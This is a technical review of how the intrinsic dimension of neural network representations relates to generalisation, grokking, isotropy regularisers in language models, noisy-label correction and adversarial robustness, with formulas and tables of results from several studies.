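Stronger weight decay or dropout lowered the last-layer dimension on both datasets. Validation accuracy also improved, up to a point. Beyond the best setting, the last-layer dimension kept falling, but accuracy and the peak dimension fell too. The drop was especially steep on CIFAR-100. Brown and colleagues suggest that excessive regularisation stops the early layers from extracting enough varied features, and that a task with 100 classes needs more of them.

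Dividing the peak dimension by the last-layer dimension combines the two tendencies. A network whose estimated dimension falls from a peak of 60 to 10 in the last layer has a ratio of 6. One whose estimate falls from 20 to 5 has a ratio of 4, even though its last-layer dimension is lower. Validation accuracy rose with this ratio across different strengths of weight decay and dropout.

The ratio is harder to interpret than the last-layer estimate because it compares different layers. It may measure both how much irrelevant variation the early layers remove and how much the late layers discard. The experiment also does not show that the falling peak reduced accuracy, because very strong weight decay or dropout could have lowered both.

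The ratio also has limited practical use, because anyone with labelled validation images can measure accuracy on them directly. Ansuini and colleagues' estimate could be more useful because it requires only training images, but it would need to predict accuracy within one architecture as reliably as it did across 14 networks.

### Dimension during grokking

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training examples, lets researchers track changes in dimension and generalisation within a single network.

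Brown and colleagues trained 16 two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. They varied the weight decay and the share of all possible problems used for training, and stopped training after 40,000 steps. In the networks that grokked, the last-layer dimension dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. The lowest dimension estimates for these networks averaged 8.53, compared with 16.16 for the networks that never generalised. When training data were scarce, the dimension sometimes spiked just before it dropped.

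*Less is More* (2025) reports a similar pattern for modular addition. The average local dimension of the training data rose in the first few thousand steps and later dropped significantly in the runs that grokked. It stayed mostly flat in the two runs that did not grok, which trained on only 10% and 15% of the problems.

In Brown and colleagues' networks, the dimension of the activations on training examples also dropped, well after training accuracy had reached 100%. The drop was therefore not just a side effect of handling unfamiliar inputs better. But the networks with dimensions of 8.53 and 16.16 also differed in weight decay and amount of data, both of which affect whether a network groks.

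*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the timing depends on the measure. It tracked the "critical dimension" of the last layer before the output. This is roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which the representations can be projected with at least a 50% chance that flat boundaries still separate the classes. A low value means that the classes are robustly separated. The critical dimension depends on the size and arrangement of the class manifolds as well as on their dimension.

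Chou and colleagues studied modular addition, the composition of permutations, and a task in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs. Accuracy on new examples rose suddenly, but the critical dimension fell gradually. The class manifolds also became smaller and lower-dimensional in both transformers and simpler networks. They argue that representations improve slowly throughout training, but the final layer quickly adapts to the training examples, which hides that progress.

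Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, the table that gives each input number its first vector. In one simple network with a fixed limit on its weights, the effective rank was about 48 at grokking, when the network generalised, and about 12 after much longer training. In a network with a slightly tighter limit, which only partly generalised, it fell from about 46 to 42. The rank at grokking therefore gave almost no hint of which network's rank would later fall sharply.

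| Source | Measure | When it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio, deepest hidden layer | Halved by step 25,000, at least 225,000 steps before generalisation |
| Chou and colleagues | Critical dimension, last layer before output | Gradually, with 5–50% of the fall on test examples before accuracy began to rise |
| Brown and colleagues | TwoNN, last layer | As accuracy rose |
| Truong | Effective rank, embedding | Settled at least 10,000 steps after generalisation |

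The results are not strictly contradictory, because the networks, layers and measures differ. The timing of compression also depends on the criterion used. Kazanskii also describes a sharp collapse close to the moment of generalisation, long after the first halving. So an argument that compression causes grokking because it comes first, or results from grokking because it comes later, would depend on the choice of measure.

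LayerNorm, a common step that rescales each activation vector to a standard size, can also change whether most compression happens before or after generalisation. When Truong added it to a small transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the embedding's compression that was complete when the network generalised fell from 87% to 25%. The remaining 75% came too late to have caused generalisation. This is evidence against the idea that networks must finish compressing before they can generalise, although it concerns the embedding and not the last layer.

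Chou and colleagues also examined a case of grokking on MNIST that earlier researchers had produced using 1,000 training images and unusually large initial weights. While test accuracy stayed low, the critical dimension rose and a linear classifier fitted separately to the same representations became less accurate. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80%, compared with about 98% for a support vector machine, a much simpler method. Standard training removed the delay. The delay therefore came from damage to the representations, so this case is a poor model of grokking in general.

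They found a similar rise in critical dimension during double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. In their example, with wrong labels in the training set, critical dimension rose while test accuracy fell. Removing the wrong labels eliminated both effects. Since critical dimension also depends on the size and arrangement of the class manifolds, the rise need not mean that the representations gained dimensions.

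### What could cause the correlation?

Low dimension may help networks generalise, but two other explanations fit the observations as well.

Lower-dimensional activations and better generalisation may have a common cause. Weight decay lowers the dimension of activations in Jacot's analysis, but it also limits how steep the learned function is, and that alone could improve accuracy. Brown and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two effects, because increasing weight decay changes both dimension and steepness.

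The randomness of ordinary training could be another common cause. Gradient descent usually estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the weights jitter. Recanatesi and colleagues model this as random noise of size σ in the weights w that compute an output from the hidden vector h. If the correct output is y, the average squared error becomes

(y − w·h)² + σ²|h|²

The second term penalises the squared length of the hidden vector. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the output depends only on the first coordinate. Setting the second coordinate to zero cuts the penalty from 25σ² to 9σ² and leaves the prediction unchanged. The noise therefore favours removing directions that the output does not use. When Recanatesi and colleagues added noise to the weights of a seven-layer network, the dimension fell more steeply across its layers, as the model predicts. But noise also affects which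 solutions training reaches, so it could improve generalisation for reasons other than lower dimension.

The other explanation is that generalising causes the drop in dimension. A network that has memorised division problems may store each one separately. Once it has learned the rule, it can give similar vectors to all the problems with the same answer, and there are only 97 answers. Dimension would then drop during grokking even if the drop did not help the network generalise. The same could happen on training examples, since the network can use the rule for those as well.

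### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment to tell these explanations apart would have to change the dimension and hold the other likely causes fixed.

1. Train many copies of one network on the same data, with the same weight decay and training schedule.
2. Add a term that steers the last layer's participation ratio to a chosen value, in some copies below the value that ordinary training produces and in others above it.
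3. Hold the total variance of the activations constant, and record the training loss, the size of the weights and the steepness of the output.
4. Give a control group a term of similar strength that does not affect the covariance eigenvalues.
5. Repeat the experiment with weak and strong weight decay. In one group, use strong weight decay but hold the dimension at the level it has under weak weight decay.
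6. Choose settings on a validation set, and compare the groups on separate test data over many random starts.

If low dimension itself helps, accuracy should depend on the chosen participation ratio even when weight decay is fixed, and preventing the fall in dimension should remove much of the benefit of strong weight decay. If weight decay helps in some other way, most of its benefit should remain even when dimension is kept from falling. If the drop in dimension during grokking is only a consequence of generalisation, networks held at a high dimension should still grok at about the usual time.

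Even this design could not isolate dimension completely, because lowering a representation's dimension can make the network's function steeper, as Jacot showed. The experimenter could measure that side effect but might not be able to prevent it. Using several different methods to lower the dimension would help, because the methods would be unlikely to share all their side effects.

No published experiment appears to have changed dimension alone. LDMNet lowers dimension but also draws images of the same class together. I-STAR, a penalty for language models, can make variance either more even or less even across directions, so researchers can test the effect of each change, but it does not hold the network's other properties fixed.

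*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closest to preventing compression during grokking. It uses the entropy of the eigenvalues, from which effective rank is calculated. Mixing representations before computing the loss at every training step kept this entropy high. A further version matched the size of the weights to that in ordinary networks. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average (p = 0.044), and the paper concludes that falling entropy, rather than weight growth, is the main driver of delayed generalisation.

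That conclusion is too strong, because mixing representations also blurs the information about each example, which could slow learning regardless of the dimension. All ten networks with mixing still grokked. If the mixing kept the entropy high to the end, they generalised without the collapse. If it only delayed the collapse, the experiment doesn't show whether the collapse or the mixing itself determined how quickly they grokked.

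Kazanskii's penalty pushes in the opposite direction and has a much larger effect, but it does not isolate dimension either, because it also shrinks the activations. It brought neighbouring examples closer together as soon as it took effect, even after he rescaled every activation vector to the same length. Targets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions produced clearly different participation ratios in the deepest layer but broadly similar accuracy curves. The exact dimension therefore seems to have mattered less than another effect of the penalty, such as smaller variance or tighter clustering.

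## Should language-model representations be compressed or spread out?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and small networks that do arithmetic. In language models, researchers have tried both compressing representations and spreading them out. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) found that models usually did slightly better on new tasks when training concentrated their representations in fewer directions. Two later groups report gains from spreading representations out. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of spread, but some of it is substantive.

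### Penalising isotropy during fine-tuning

Language-model representations are far from isotropic (having equal variance in every direction), because a few "outlier dimensions" hold most of the variance. Many language researchers considered this a defect and tried to even out the variance. Rudman and Eickhoff doubted the measurements behind that view. Their regulariser, I-STAR, raises or lowers isotropy using a score called IsoScore*. The score is calculated as follows for vectors with d entries, with eigenvalues of 4 and 1 as an example.

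1. Compute the covariance matrix of the vectors in the training batch.
2. Mix it with a covariance matrix from a much larger sample, in the proportions 1 − ζ and ζ.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the mixture. In the example, these are 4 and 1, and d = 2.
4. Rescale the eigenvalues so that their squares add up to d. They become 1.37 and 0.34.
5. Take the distance from this list to (1, 1, …, 1) and divide it by its largest possible value, √(2(d − √d)). The result is the isotropy defect δ, here 0.70.
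6. Compute φ = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d², here 0.735.
7. Compute the score (dφ − 1)/(d − 1), here 0.47.

The score is 1 for perfect isotropy and 0 when all the variance lies in one direction. Step 2 matters because a batch often contains fewer vectors than there are dimensions, which makes the batch's isotropy look too low. Rudman and Eickhoff computed the second matrix from 250,000 vectors and updated it after every pass through the data. Without this matrix, performance on one task fell by 0.8% to 6.2%, depending on the model.

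Despite its unfamiliar form, the score is the participation ratio (PR) on a new scale. Substituting step 5 into step 6 gives φ = PR/d, so

IsoScore* = (PR − 1)/(d − 1)

Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.47, which gives the same 0.47. I-STAR therefore acts on linear dimension. Unlike Kazanskii's penalty, it can be reduced only a little by shrinking all the activations, because uniform shrinking leaves the participation ratio of a batch unchanged. The score depends slightly on scale only because of the fixed matrix from step 2.

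The training loss is

total loss = task loss + β · (1 − IsoScore*)

A positive β rewards isotropy and a negative β penalises it. The score covers the vectors from all layers pooled together.

Rudman and Eickhoff tested I-STAR on BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three language models from 2018 and 2019 that learn by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned each one (trained it further on a specific task) for nine tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The table gives some of the results, with averages and standard deviations over five random seeds. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a text answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

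| Model and task | No penalty | Isotropy penalised |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, RTE | 71.34 ± 0.81 | 72.56 ± 1.29 |
| ALBERT, QNLI | 90.28 ± 0.42 | 91.41 ± 0.43 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 87.02 ± 0.11 | 87.76 ± 0.11 |
| BERT, QQP | 90.44 ± 0.11 | 90.36 ± 0.05 |
| DistilBERT, RTE | 56.82 ± 0.67 | 58.05 ± 0.95 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 87.40 ± 0.34 | 86.25 ± 0.32 |

The score rose in 21 of the 27 pairs of model and task, stayed the same in one and fell in five. The median change was a gain of 0.29 points. Only seven of the gains are larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, and the gain for ALBERT on RTE is not one of them. The loss for DistilBERT on QNLI is also larger than that sum.

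Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned I-STAR more than the other methods. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and length of training for every method, but for I-STAR they also tried six values of β and four of ζ. The best of these 24 combinations can beat the baseline by luck if the same data are used to choose it and to report its result.

The sign of the best β is more convincing. Three of the six values tested were positive, yet the best value was negative for every model and task. This is good evidence that these models did better with less isotropy than with more, though the evidence that they did better with a penalty than without one is weaker.

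Intrinsic dimension rose and fell with isotropy. On movie reviews, TwoNN estimates were lower for models trained with a negative β and higher for those trained with a positive one. However, rewarding isotropy mostly changed the early layers, and the late layers stayed highly anisotropic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the last layers were isotropic.

### Cosine similarity depends on where the cloud lies

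Earlier researchers mostly measured isotropy by the average cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. In BERT and GPT-2, the average approaches 1. Researchers took this as a sign that the representations lie in a narrow cone and leave most of the available space unused.

Rudman and Eickhoff object that average cosine similarity depends on how far the centre of the vectors is from the origin. For example, a cloud of points in the plane can be isotropic, with the same variance in every direction, but have its centre 10 standard deviations from the origin. The points then all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and their average cosine similarity is about 0.99. Moving the centre to the origin lowers the average to 0 without changing the cloud's shape.

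Conversely, if half the vectors equal (1, 0) and the other half equal (−1, 0), their average cosine similarity is about 0, but they have only one linear dimension and an IsoScore* of 0.

The general rule is simple. Scale n vectors to length 1, and let m be their mean. Then

average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs = n/(n − 1) · (1 − |m|²)

The average therefore depends only on the length of m. It is largest when the unit vectors sum to zero, which can happen whether they span one dimension or a thousand.

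This affects CosReg, a regulariser that adds the average cosine similarity to the loss to make representations more isotropic. When Rudman and Eickhoff applied it to the last layer of their three models, it moved the mean of the activations toward zero. But on movie reviews, IsoScore* was still between 0.004 and 0.007, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6 in a 768-dimensional layer. CosReg also lowered the task score in 20 of the 27 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, by more than five points for ALBERT on RTE.

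### Wider spread and better prediction

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next word, or word fragment, of a text. Researchers score these predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

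Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, compared perplexity with "dispersion", the average cosine distance between representations. They ran 100,000 passages of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) through each of several models, grouped the passages by perplexity, and measured the last layer's dispersion within each group. In the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, passages with lower perplexity, which the model predicted better, had more dispersed representations. The relationship held for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers, but was clear only in the deeper layers.

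This correlation comes from comparing easy texts with hard ones within a single model, so it does not show that models with more dispersion are better. On QuAIL reading-test questions that the models answered correctly, dispersion was 0.194 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.089 in one with 8 billion.

Within one model, though, dispersion can differ between right and wrong answers even when perplexity barely does. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8-billion-weight model's representations had a dispersion of 0.080 for questions it got wrong and 0.140 for questions it got right. The perplexity of the questions was almost the same, at 4.42 and 4.53.

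Li and colleagues also asked whether the representations of similar contexts spread apart. They collected 500 groups of 100 passages, with every passage in a group followed by the same ten words. As they trained a model on this kind of text, the cosine distances between its representations grew both between groups and within them. This could mean that the groups expanded, which would be the opposite of neural collapse, or that the mean of all the representations moved toward the origin, which would also increase both distances.

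To test the effect of dispersion directly, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on Wikipedia text, once with a term that rewards dispersion in the last layer and once with a term that penalises it. The table shows perplexity after 1,000 training steps (lower is better).

| Learning rate | Ordinary training | Pushed apart | Pulled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
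| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Pulling representations together clearly did harm, while the benefit of pushing them apart is small and less certain. The gain was only 1.2% at the best learning rate, which was the lowest one tried, so a better-tuned baseline might remove it. Training was also very short, at 1,000 steps of 32,768 tokens (about 33 million tokens in total), and perplexity was still falling fast when it ended.

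The gains were larger when the model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia text and Python code and the extra term pushed apart only pairs of vectors from different sources. At the lowest learning rate, perplexity fell from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code. However, this term reaches its best value when all the Wikipedia vectors point one way and all the code vectors point the opposite way, which requires only one dimension.

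Li and colleagues' results suggest that a large shared component in the representations can be harmful, but they do not show that language models need more dimensions. A plausible reason for the harm is that transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before the next operation uses it. If the average cosine similarity is 0.95, about 95% of the squared length is the same for every context, and only 5% is left to tell contexts apart. Later weights can amplify that 5%, but only if they are larger.

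### Liu and colleagues' dispersion loss

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, found that in small models such as GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, the representations of the words in a passage become more aligned from layer to layer. In GPT-2, nearly all cosine similarities end up close to 1. This "condensation" is weaker in larger models of the same families. The same difference between smaller and larger models appeared in four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of one component. In Olmo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, condensation was strongest before training and then declined.

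Liu and colleagues suspected that condensation holds small models back. To counteract it, they add the following term to the training loss:

R = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ))

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the representations of two words in the same passage, the sum runs over all pairs, and τ is a constant, normally 1. A pair adds most to the sum when its angle is small. Training applies the term in every layer.

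Unlike an average of cosines, this term does favour more dimensions. With the sum replaced by an average, which changes R only by a constant, its value for large numbers of vectors is

- 0 if all the vectors point the same way,
- −0.38 if half point one way and half the opposite way,
- −0.46 if they spread evenly around a circle,
- −0.50 if they are all perpendicular to one another.

About three-quarters of the possible reduction therefore requires only one linear dimension. The rest rewards the use of further dimensions.

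In their first experiments, Liu and colleagues trained finished models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows the average score on ten language benchmarks, mostly over three random seeds. The fourth column shows scores for a variant that acts on the covariance matrix.

| Model | Before extra training | Ordinary loss | Decorrelation | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
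| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.41 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 38.81 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 46.62 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.01 | 55.68 |

Models trained with the dispersion loss scored 0.66 to 1.52 points higher than those trained with the ordinary loss, a gain several times the typical variation between seeds. Tuning cannot explain all of this gain, because Liu and colleagues tried seven combinations of strength and τ on GPT-2, and even the worst beat the ordinary loss by 0.32 points. The dispersion term helped more in the second half of the layers, where condensation is strongest.

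However, the results depend on how the vectors are spread out. Another variant increases the straight-line distance between vectors and penalises their length, since they could otherwise grow without limit. It helped three of the models slightly but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 54.57 to 46.22. Liu and colleagues attribute its instability to the difficulty of balancing the distance and length terms.

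Next, they trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens of web text, once with the dispersion loss and once without.

| Benchmark | Ordinary loss | Dispersion loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 34.0 | 32.0 | −2.0 |
| LAMBADA | 24.0 | 27.5 | +3.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 15.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| PIQA | 64.5 | 68.5 | +4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.8 | 45.2 | +7.4 |
| WinoGrande | 58.0 | 54.5 | −3.5 |
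| ARC, easy | 41.5 | 40.0 | −1.5 |
| ARC, challenge | 22.0 | 24.5 | +2.5 |
| MedMCQA | 26.5 | 29.5 | +3.0 |
| MMLU | 24.6 | 24.9 | +0.3 |
| Average | 34.84 | 36.01 | +1.17 |

The average rose by 1.17 points, but four of the ten scores fell, and the comparison has no repeated runs. Almost two-thirds of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure of quality for models of this size, because the four GPT-2 models in the same paper score slightly lower on it as they get larger. On MMLU, both networks did no better than guessing among four answers.

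The benchmarks may also have too few questions. On eight of the ten, every score is a multiple of 0.5, as would happen if each used 200 questions. In that case, chance alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of up to about 1.3 points, which is larger than the gain itself. The experiments on finished models, which were repeated, are therefore better evidence for the dispersion loss than the far more expensive run from scratch.

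### Where the results still conflict

The apparent contradiction is partly about terminology. The penalty Li and colleagues use to push vectors apart is CosReg with a different strength, and it need not make a representation more isotropic. A model could have both the small mean that Li and colleagues recommend and the low participation ratio that Rudman and Eickhoff recommend.

The two groups still obtained opposite results with the same kind of term, perhaps partly because they weighted it differently. Rudman and Eickhoff always gave CosReg a weight of 1, following earlier work. Li and colleagues chose the weight on validation data, and on the mixture of text and code the best values were between 0.001 and 0.02. A term that helps at a low weight can easily do harm at a weight 50 to 1,000 times higher.

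Liu and colleagues' decorrelation variant is harder to reconcile with I-STAR. It penalises S, the sum of the squared covariances between different entries of the representation. If every entry has a variance of 1, then

PR = d²/(d + S)

so a smaller S means a higher linear dimension. This is also the effect of I-STAR with a positive β, which Rudman and Eickhoff found harmful. Yet decorrelation beat the ordinary loss on all four models, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. It did less well than the dispersion loss, which suggests that changing the angles between vectors accounts for part of the benefit. But Liu and colleagues do not report how any of their losses changed the participation ratio or the intrinsic dimension.

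One explanation is that compression removes directions that the tasks' outputs do not use. To answer yes or no, a model needs only one direction in its last layer, as in neural collapse with two classes. To mark an answer in a passage, as in SQuAD, it needs about two, because it gives each word one score as the start of the answer and another as the end. Rudman and Eickhoff give a related explanation, citing Mickus and colleagues (2024), who argue that isotropy and tight clusters are incompatible goals.

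To predict the next word, GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible words and word fragments, and each score is a linear function of a vector with 768 entries. If the vectors spanned only ten directions, the scores could vary in only ten independent ways. A penalty that reduced the dimension this far would remove distinctions the model needs.

The studies also differ in the stage of training. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model in a few passes through a small dataset. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that pushing toward isotropy may fail at this stage because it requires large changes in little time, and they suggest trying I-STAR during pretraining. Pretraining a next-word prediction model with I-STAR, using both signs of β and recording perplexity and the participation ratio, would test the two explanations more directly than any of the three studies does.

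Model size also limits the conclusions, because none of the three groups used a spreading loss to train a model with more than 1.7 billion weights. Larger models show less condensation, so they may have less to gain. Liu and colleagues think their loss could still help larger models, but they have not tested this.

### Dimension rises in the middle layers

Whether a model should use more or fewer dimensions may depend on the layer. In language models, as in image classifiers, the estimated dimension rises and then falls across the layers. According to Osman and colleagues' summary, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that it rises sharply in the intermediate layers of transformers and falls again toward the output. They interpret the peak as the stage at which a model combines abstract linguistic information.

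Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 28 openly available models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They estimated the dimension of the representation of the last token before the answer, using TwoNN, Gride and an older maximum-likelihood estimator. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to a running vector, called the residual stream. Across the layers, the dimension of the updates rose to a clear peak and then fell, while that of the running vector changed more gradually.

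Joshi and colleagues passed models' intermediate vectors directly to the final output step to find out when a model settles on an answer. In most models, confident answers began to appear close to the peak in dimension. Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier and finish with a lower dimension. Adding worked examples to the question made the rise and fall steeper.

This pattern could reconcile opposite correlations. Joshi and colleagues cite one study that links lower dimension to faster adaptation, and another in which the high-dimensional phase predicts generalisation and transfer to other language tasks. Brown and colleagues' image classifiers were also most accurate when dimension rose to a high peak and then fell to a low value in the last layer.

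The shape of these curves should be interpreted with caution, however, both because of Schulte and Rügamer's objection to comparing estimates between layers and because the choice of words can change the curve. Osman and colleagues examined how often the nearest neighbours of a word's representation in Qwen3-8B belong to the same word in other contexts. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them did. By the last layers, the share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets of words. An estimate can therefore describe a single word's cluster in one layer and the whole vocabulary in a later one. The datasets where this switch occurred had a pronounced late peak in estimated dimension, and the others did not.

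If the middle layers need many dimensions and the last layers few, a regulariser should treat them differently. I-STAR instead computes one score from all the layers together. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried applying it to one layer at a time, on a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For BERT and ALBERT, regularising some single layers gave better results than using the pooled score, but there was no consistent pattern in which layers worked better.

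## Does low-dimensional structure protect against wrong labels and adversarial inputs?

Robustness can mean learning well from training data that contain wrong labels, or resisting inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Reducing dimension might help with wrong labels because memorising exceptions seems to take extra dimensions. It might help with altered inputs because an attacker has fewer ways to influence a network that responds to fewer directions. The evidence is stronger for wrong labels, although the best-known method for handling them monitors dimension rather than penalising it.

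### Local dimension rises as a network memorises wrong labels

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with 40% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. During training they estimated the local intrinsic dimension around each representation in the last hidden layer. Their estimator is the older maximum-likelihood method that includes TwoNN as a special case:

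estimated dimension = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_max))

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, and r_max is the distance to the farthest neighbour in the group.

With correct labels, the average estimate fell during training as test accuracy rose. With wrong labels, the estimate fell at first and then climbed, while test accuracy rose and then dropped. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends on SVHN and CIFAR-100. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the later rise in the estimate as typical of poorly regularised networks.

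Ma and colleagues explain the rise in dimensionality by how the network fits mislabelled images. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Early in training, its representation lies among those of other cats. To fit the label, the network has to move it in among the dogs, where it is an outlier because it still differs from them in many ways. The region around it therefore needs more dimensions to accommodate it.

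The estimate also reflects how well the classes are separated. Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours from random batches of 128 images. With ten classes, a batch contains only about 13 images of each, so the neighbours have to include images from other classes. Suppose 12 neighbours share the image's class and lie at a tenth of r_max, while the other eight lie at about r_max. The estimate is then 0.7. If the class spreads out until those 12 neighbours lie at half of r_max, the estimate rises to 2.4, even if the class's number of dimensions has not changed. A rising estimate is still a useful sign of memorisation, but it may indicate that classes are becoming less compact rather than gaining dimensions.

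### Using the rise to correct the labels

Dimensionality-driven learning uses this signal to decide when to stop trusting the labels.

1. Train normally, and estimate the average local dimension after each pass through the data.
2. When the estimate exceeds its recent average by more than two standard deviations, restore the weights from the previous pass.
3. From then on, replace each label y with a mixture of y and the network's own predicted class ŷ:

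y* = αy + (1 − α)ŷ

4. Recalculate α after every pass:

α = exp(−(i/T) · (current dimension / lowest earlier dimension))

where i is the number of the current pass and T is the total number of passes.

Suppose training is halfway through and the dimension is 20% above its minimum. Then α = exp(−0.5 × 1.2), or about 0.55. If the label is "dog" but the network predicts "cat", the new target is 55% "dog" and 45% "cat".

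In this formula, time affects α more than dimension does. If the dimension had stayed at its minimum, α would still fall to 0.61 by the halfway point and 0.37 by the end. The dimension estimate therefore matters mainly for choosing when the correction begins.

The table gives some of the test accuracies, averaged over five runs. Bootstrapping also mixes labels with the network's predictions, but it does not monitor dimension. Forward correction adjusts the predictions with a matrix that describes the label errors.

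| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Bootstrapping | Forward correction | Dimensionality-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | 45.51% | 50.45% | 82.88% | 94.73% |
| SVHN | 20% | 79.10% | 81.21% | 85.51% | 87.63% |
| SVHN | 40% | 62.92% | 63.25% | 79.09% | 82.68% |
| SVHN | 60% | 38.54% | 47.61% | 62.57% | 80.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 89.31% | 89.06% | 90.27% | 89.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 81.52% | 81.19% | 84.61% | 85.13% |
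| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 73.51% | 76.67% | 82.84% | 83.36% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, and estimating the dimension adds only 1–2% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, however, the method beat forward correction by only half a point. Ma and colleagues also did not include a simple control, ordinary training stopped at the turning point. Their curves show the other methods losing much of their accuracy late in training, so early stopping might account for a good part of the advantage.

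Low-dimensional representations did not guarantee accuracy. With 60% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, another correction method produced low-dimensional representations but low accuracy, which Ma and colleagues attribute to underfitting. Robustness to wrong labels also does not require extreme compression. GRSVNet barely fitted random labels, but coding rate reduction also coped well with label errors while compressing each class much less than GRSVNet did.

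All these experiments used errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Human annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs. A mislabelled image would then be less of an outlier in its new class, and the dimension might be a weaker signal. Ma and colleagues leave the effect of such uneven errors open. *CoLafier* (2024) later used local intrinsic dimension to guide the cleaning of wrong labels.

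### Why a small change can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. The attacker usually has a budget ε, the most that each pixel can change. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and a change this small is hard to see.

Small changes to an image can have a large effect because it has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network computes a score w·x in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes each number by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.96 to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.017.

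In a real network, the attacker can find the harmful direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss, then brings the image back within the budget if the step exceeded it.

If natural images vary in only 20 directions and the network ignores all the others, most of a random perturbation has no effect. In a flat space, only about 8% of the length of a random change to 3,072 input values lies within those 20 directions. But an attacker can aim the change at the directions to which the network responds. Protection depends on how steep the network's function is in those directions, and Jacot's analysis shows that a network with too few dimensions can be extremely steep.

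A low-dimensional representation can also depend on every input dimension. For example, the score w·x has only one dimension, but the attacker can still change it through all 3,072 pixel values. Compressing the representations of natural images restricts where the network maps those images, but not where it maps an image that has left the data manifold.

A link between dimension and robustness has some theoretical support. Ma and colleagues cite Amsaleg and colleagues (2017), who showed that the change needed to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks as the local intrinsic dimension and the sample size grow. But that result concerns a simpler classifier and does not show that compressing a neural network's hidden layer will protect the network.

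### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so a few parameters determined each image.

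They attacked classifiers with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the point on the manifold nearest to each altered image, they adjusted the shift, shear, scale and rotation until the program's drawing matched the altered image as closely as possible. The result was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

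Projecting images back onto the manifold might undo these attacks, but a classifier could not use the projection from Stutz and colleagues because it would not know the correct letter and font, which they fixed during the projection. For photographs, the manifold is also unknown.

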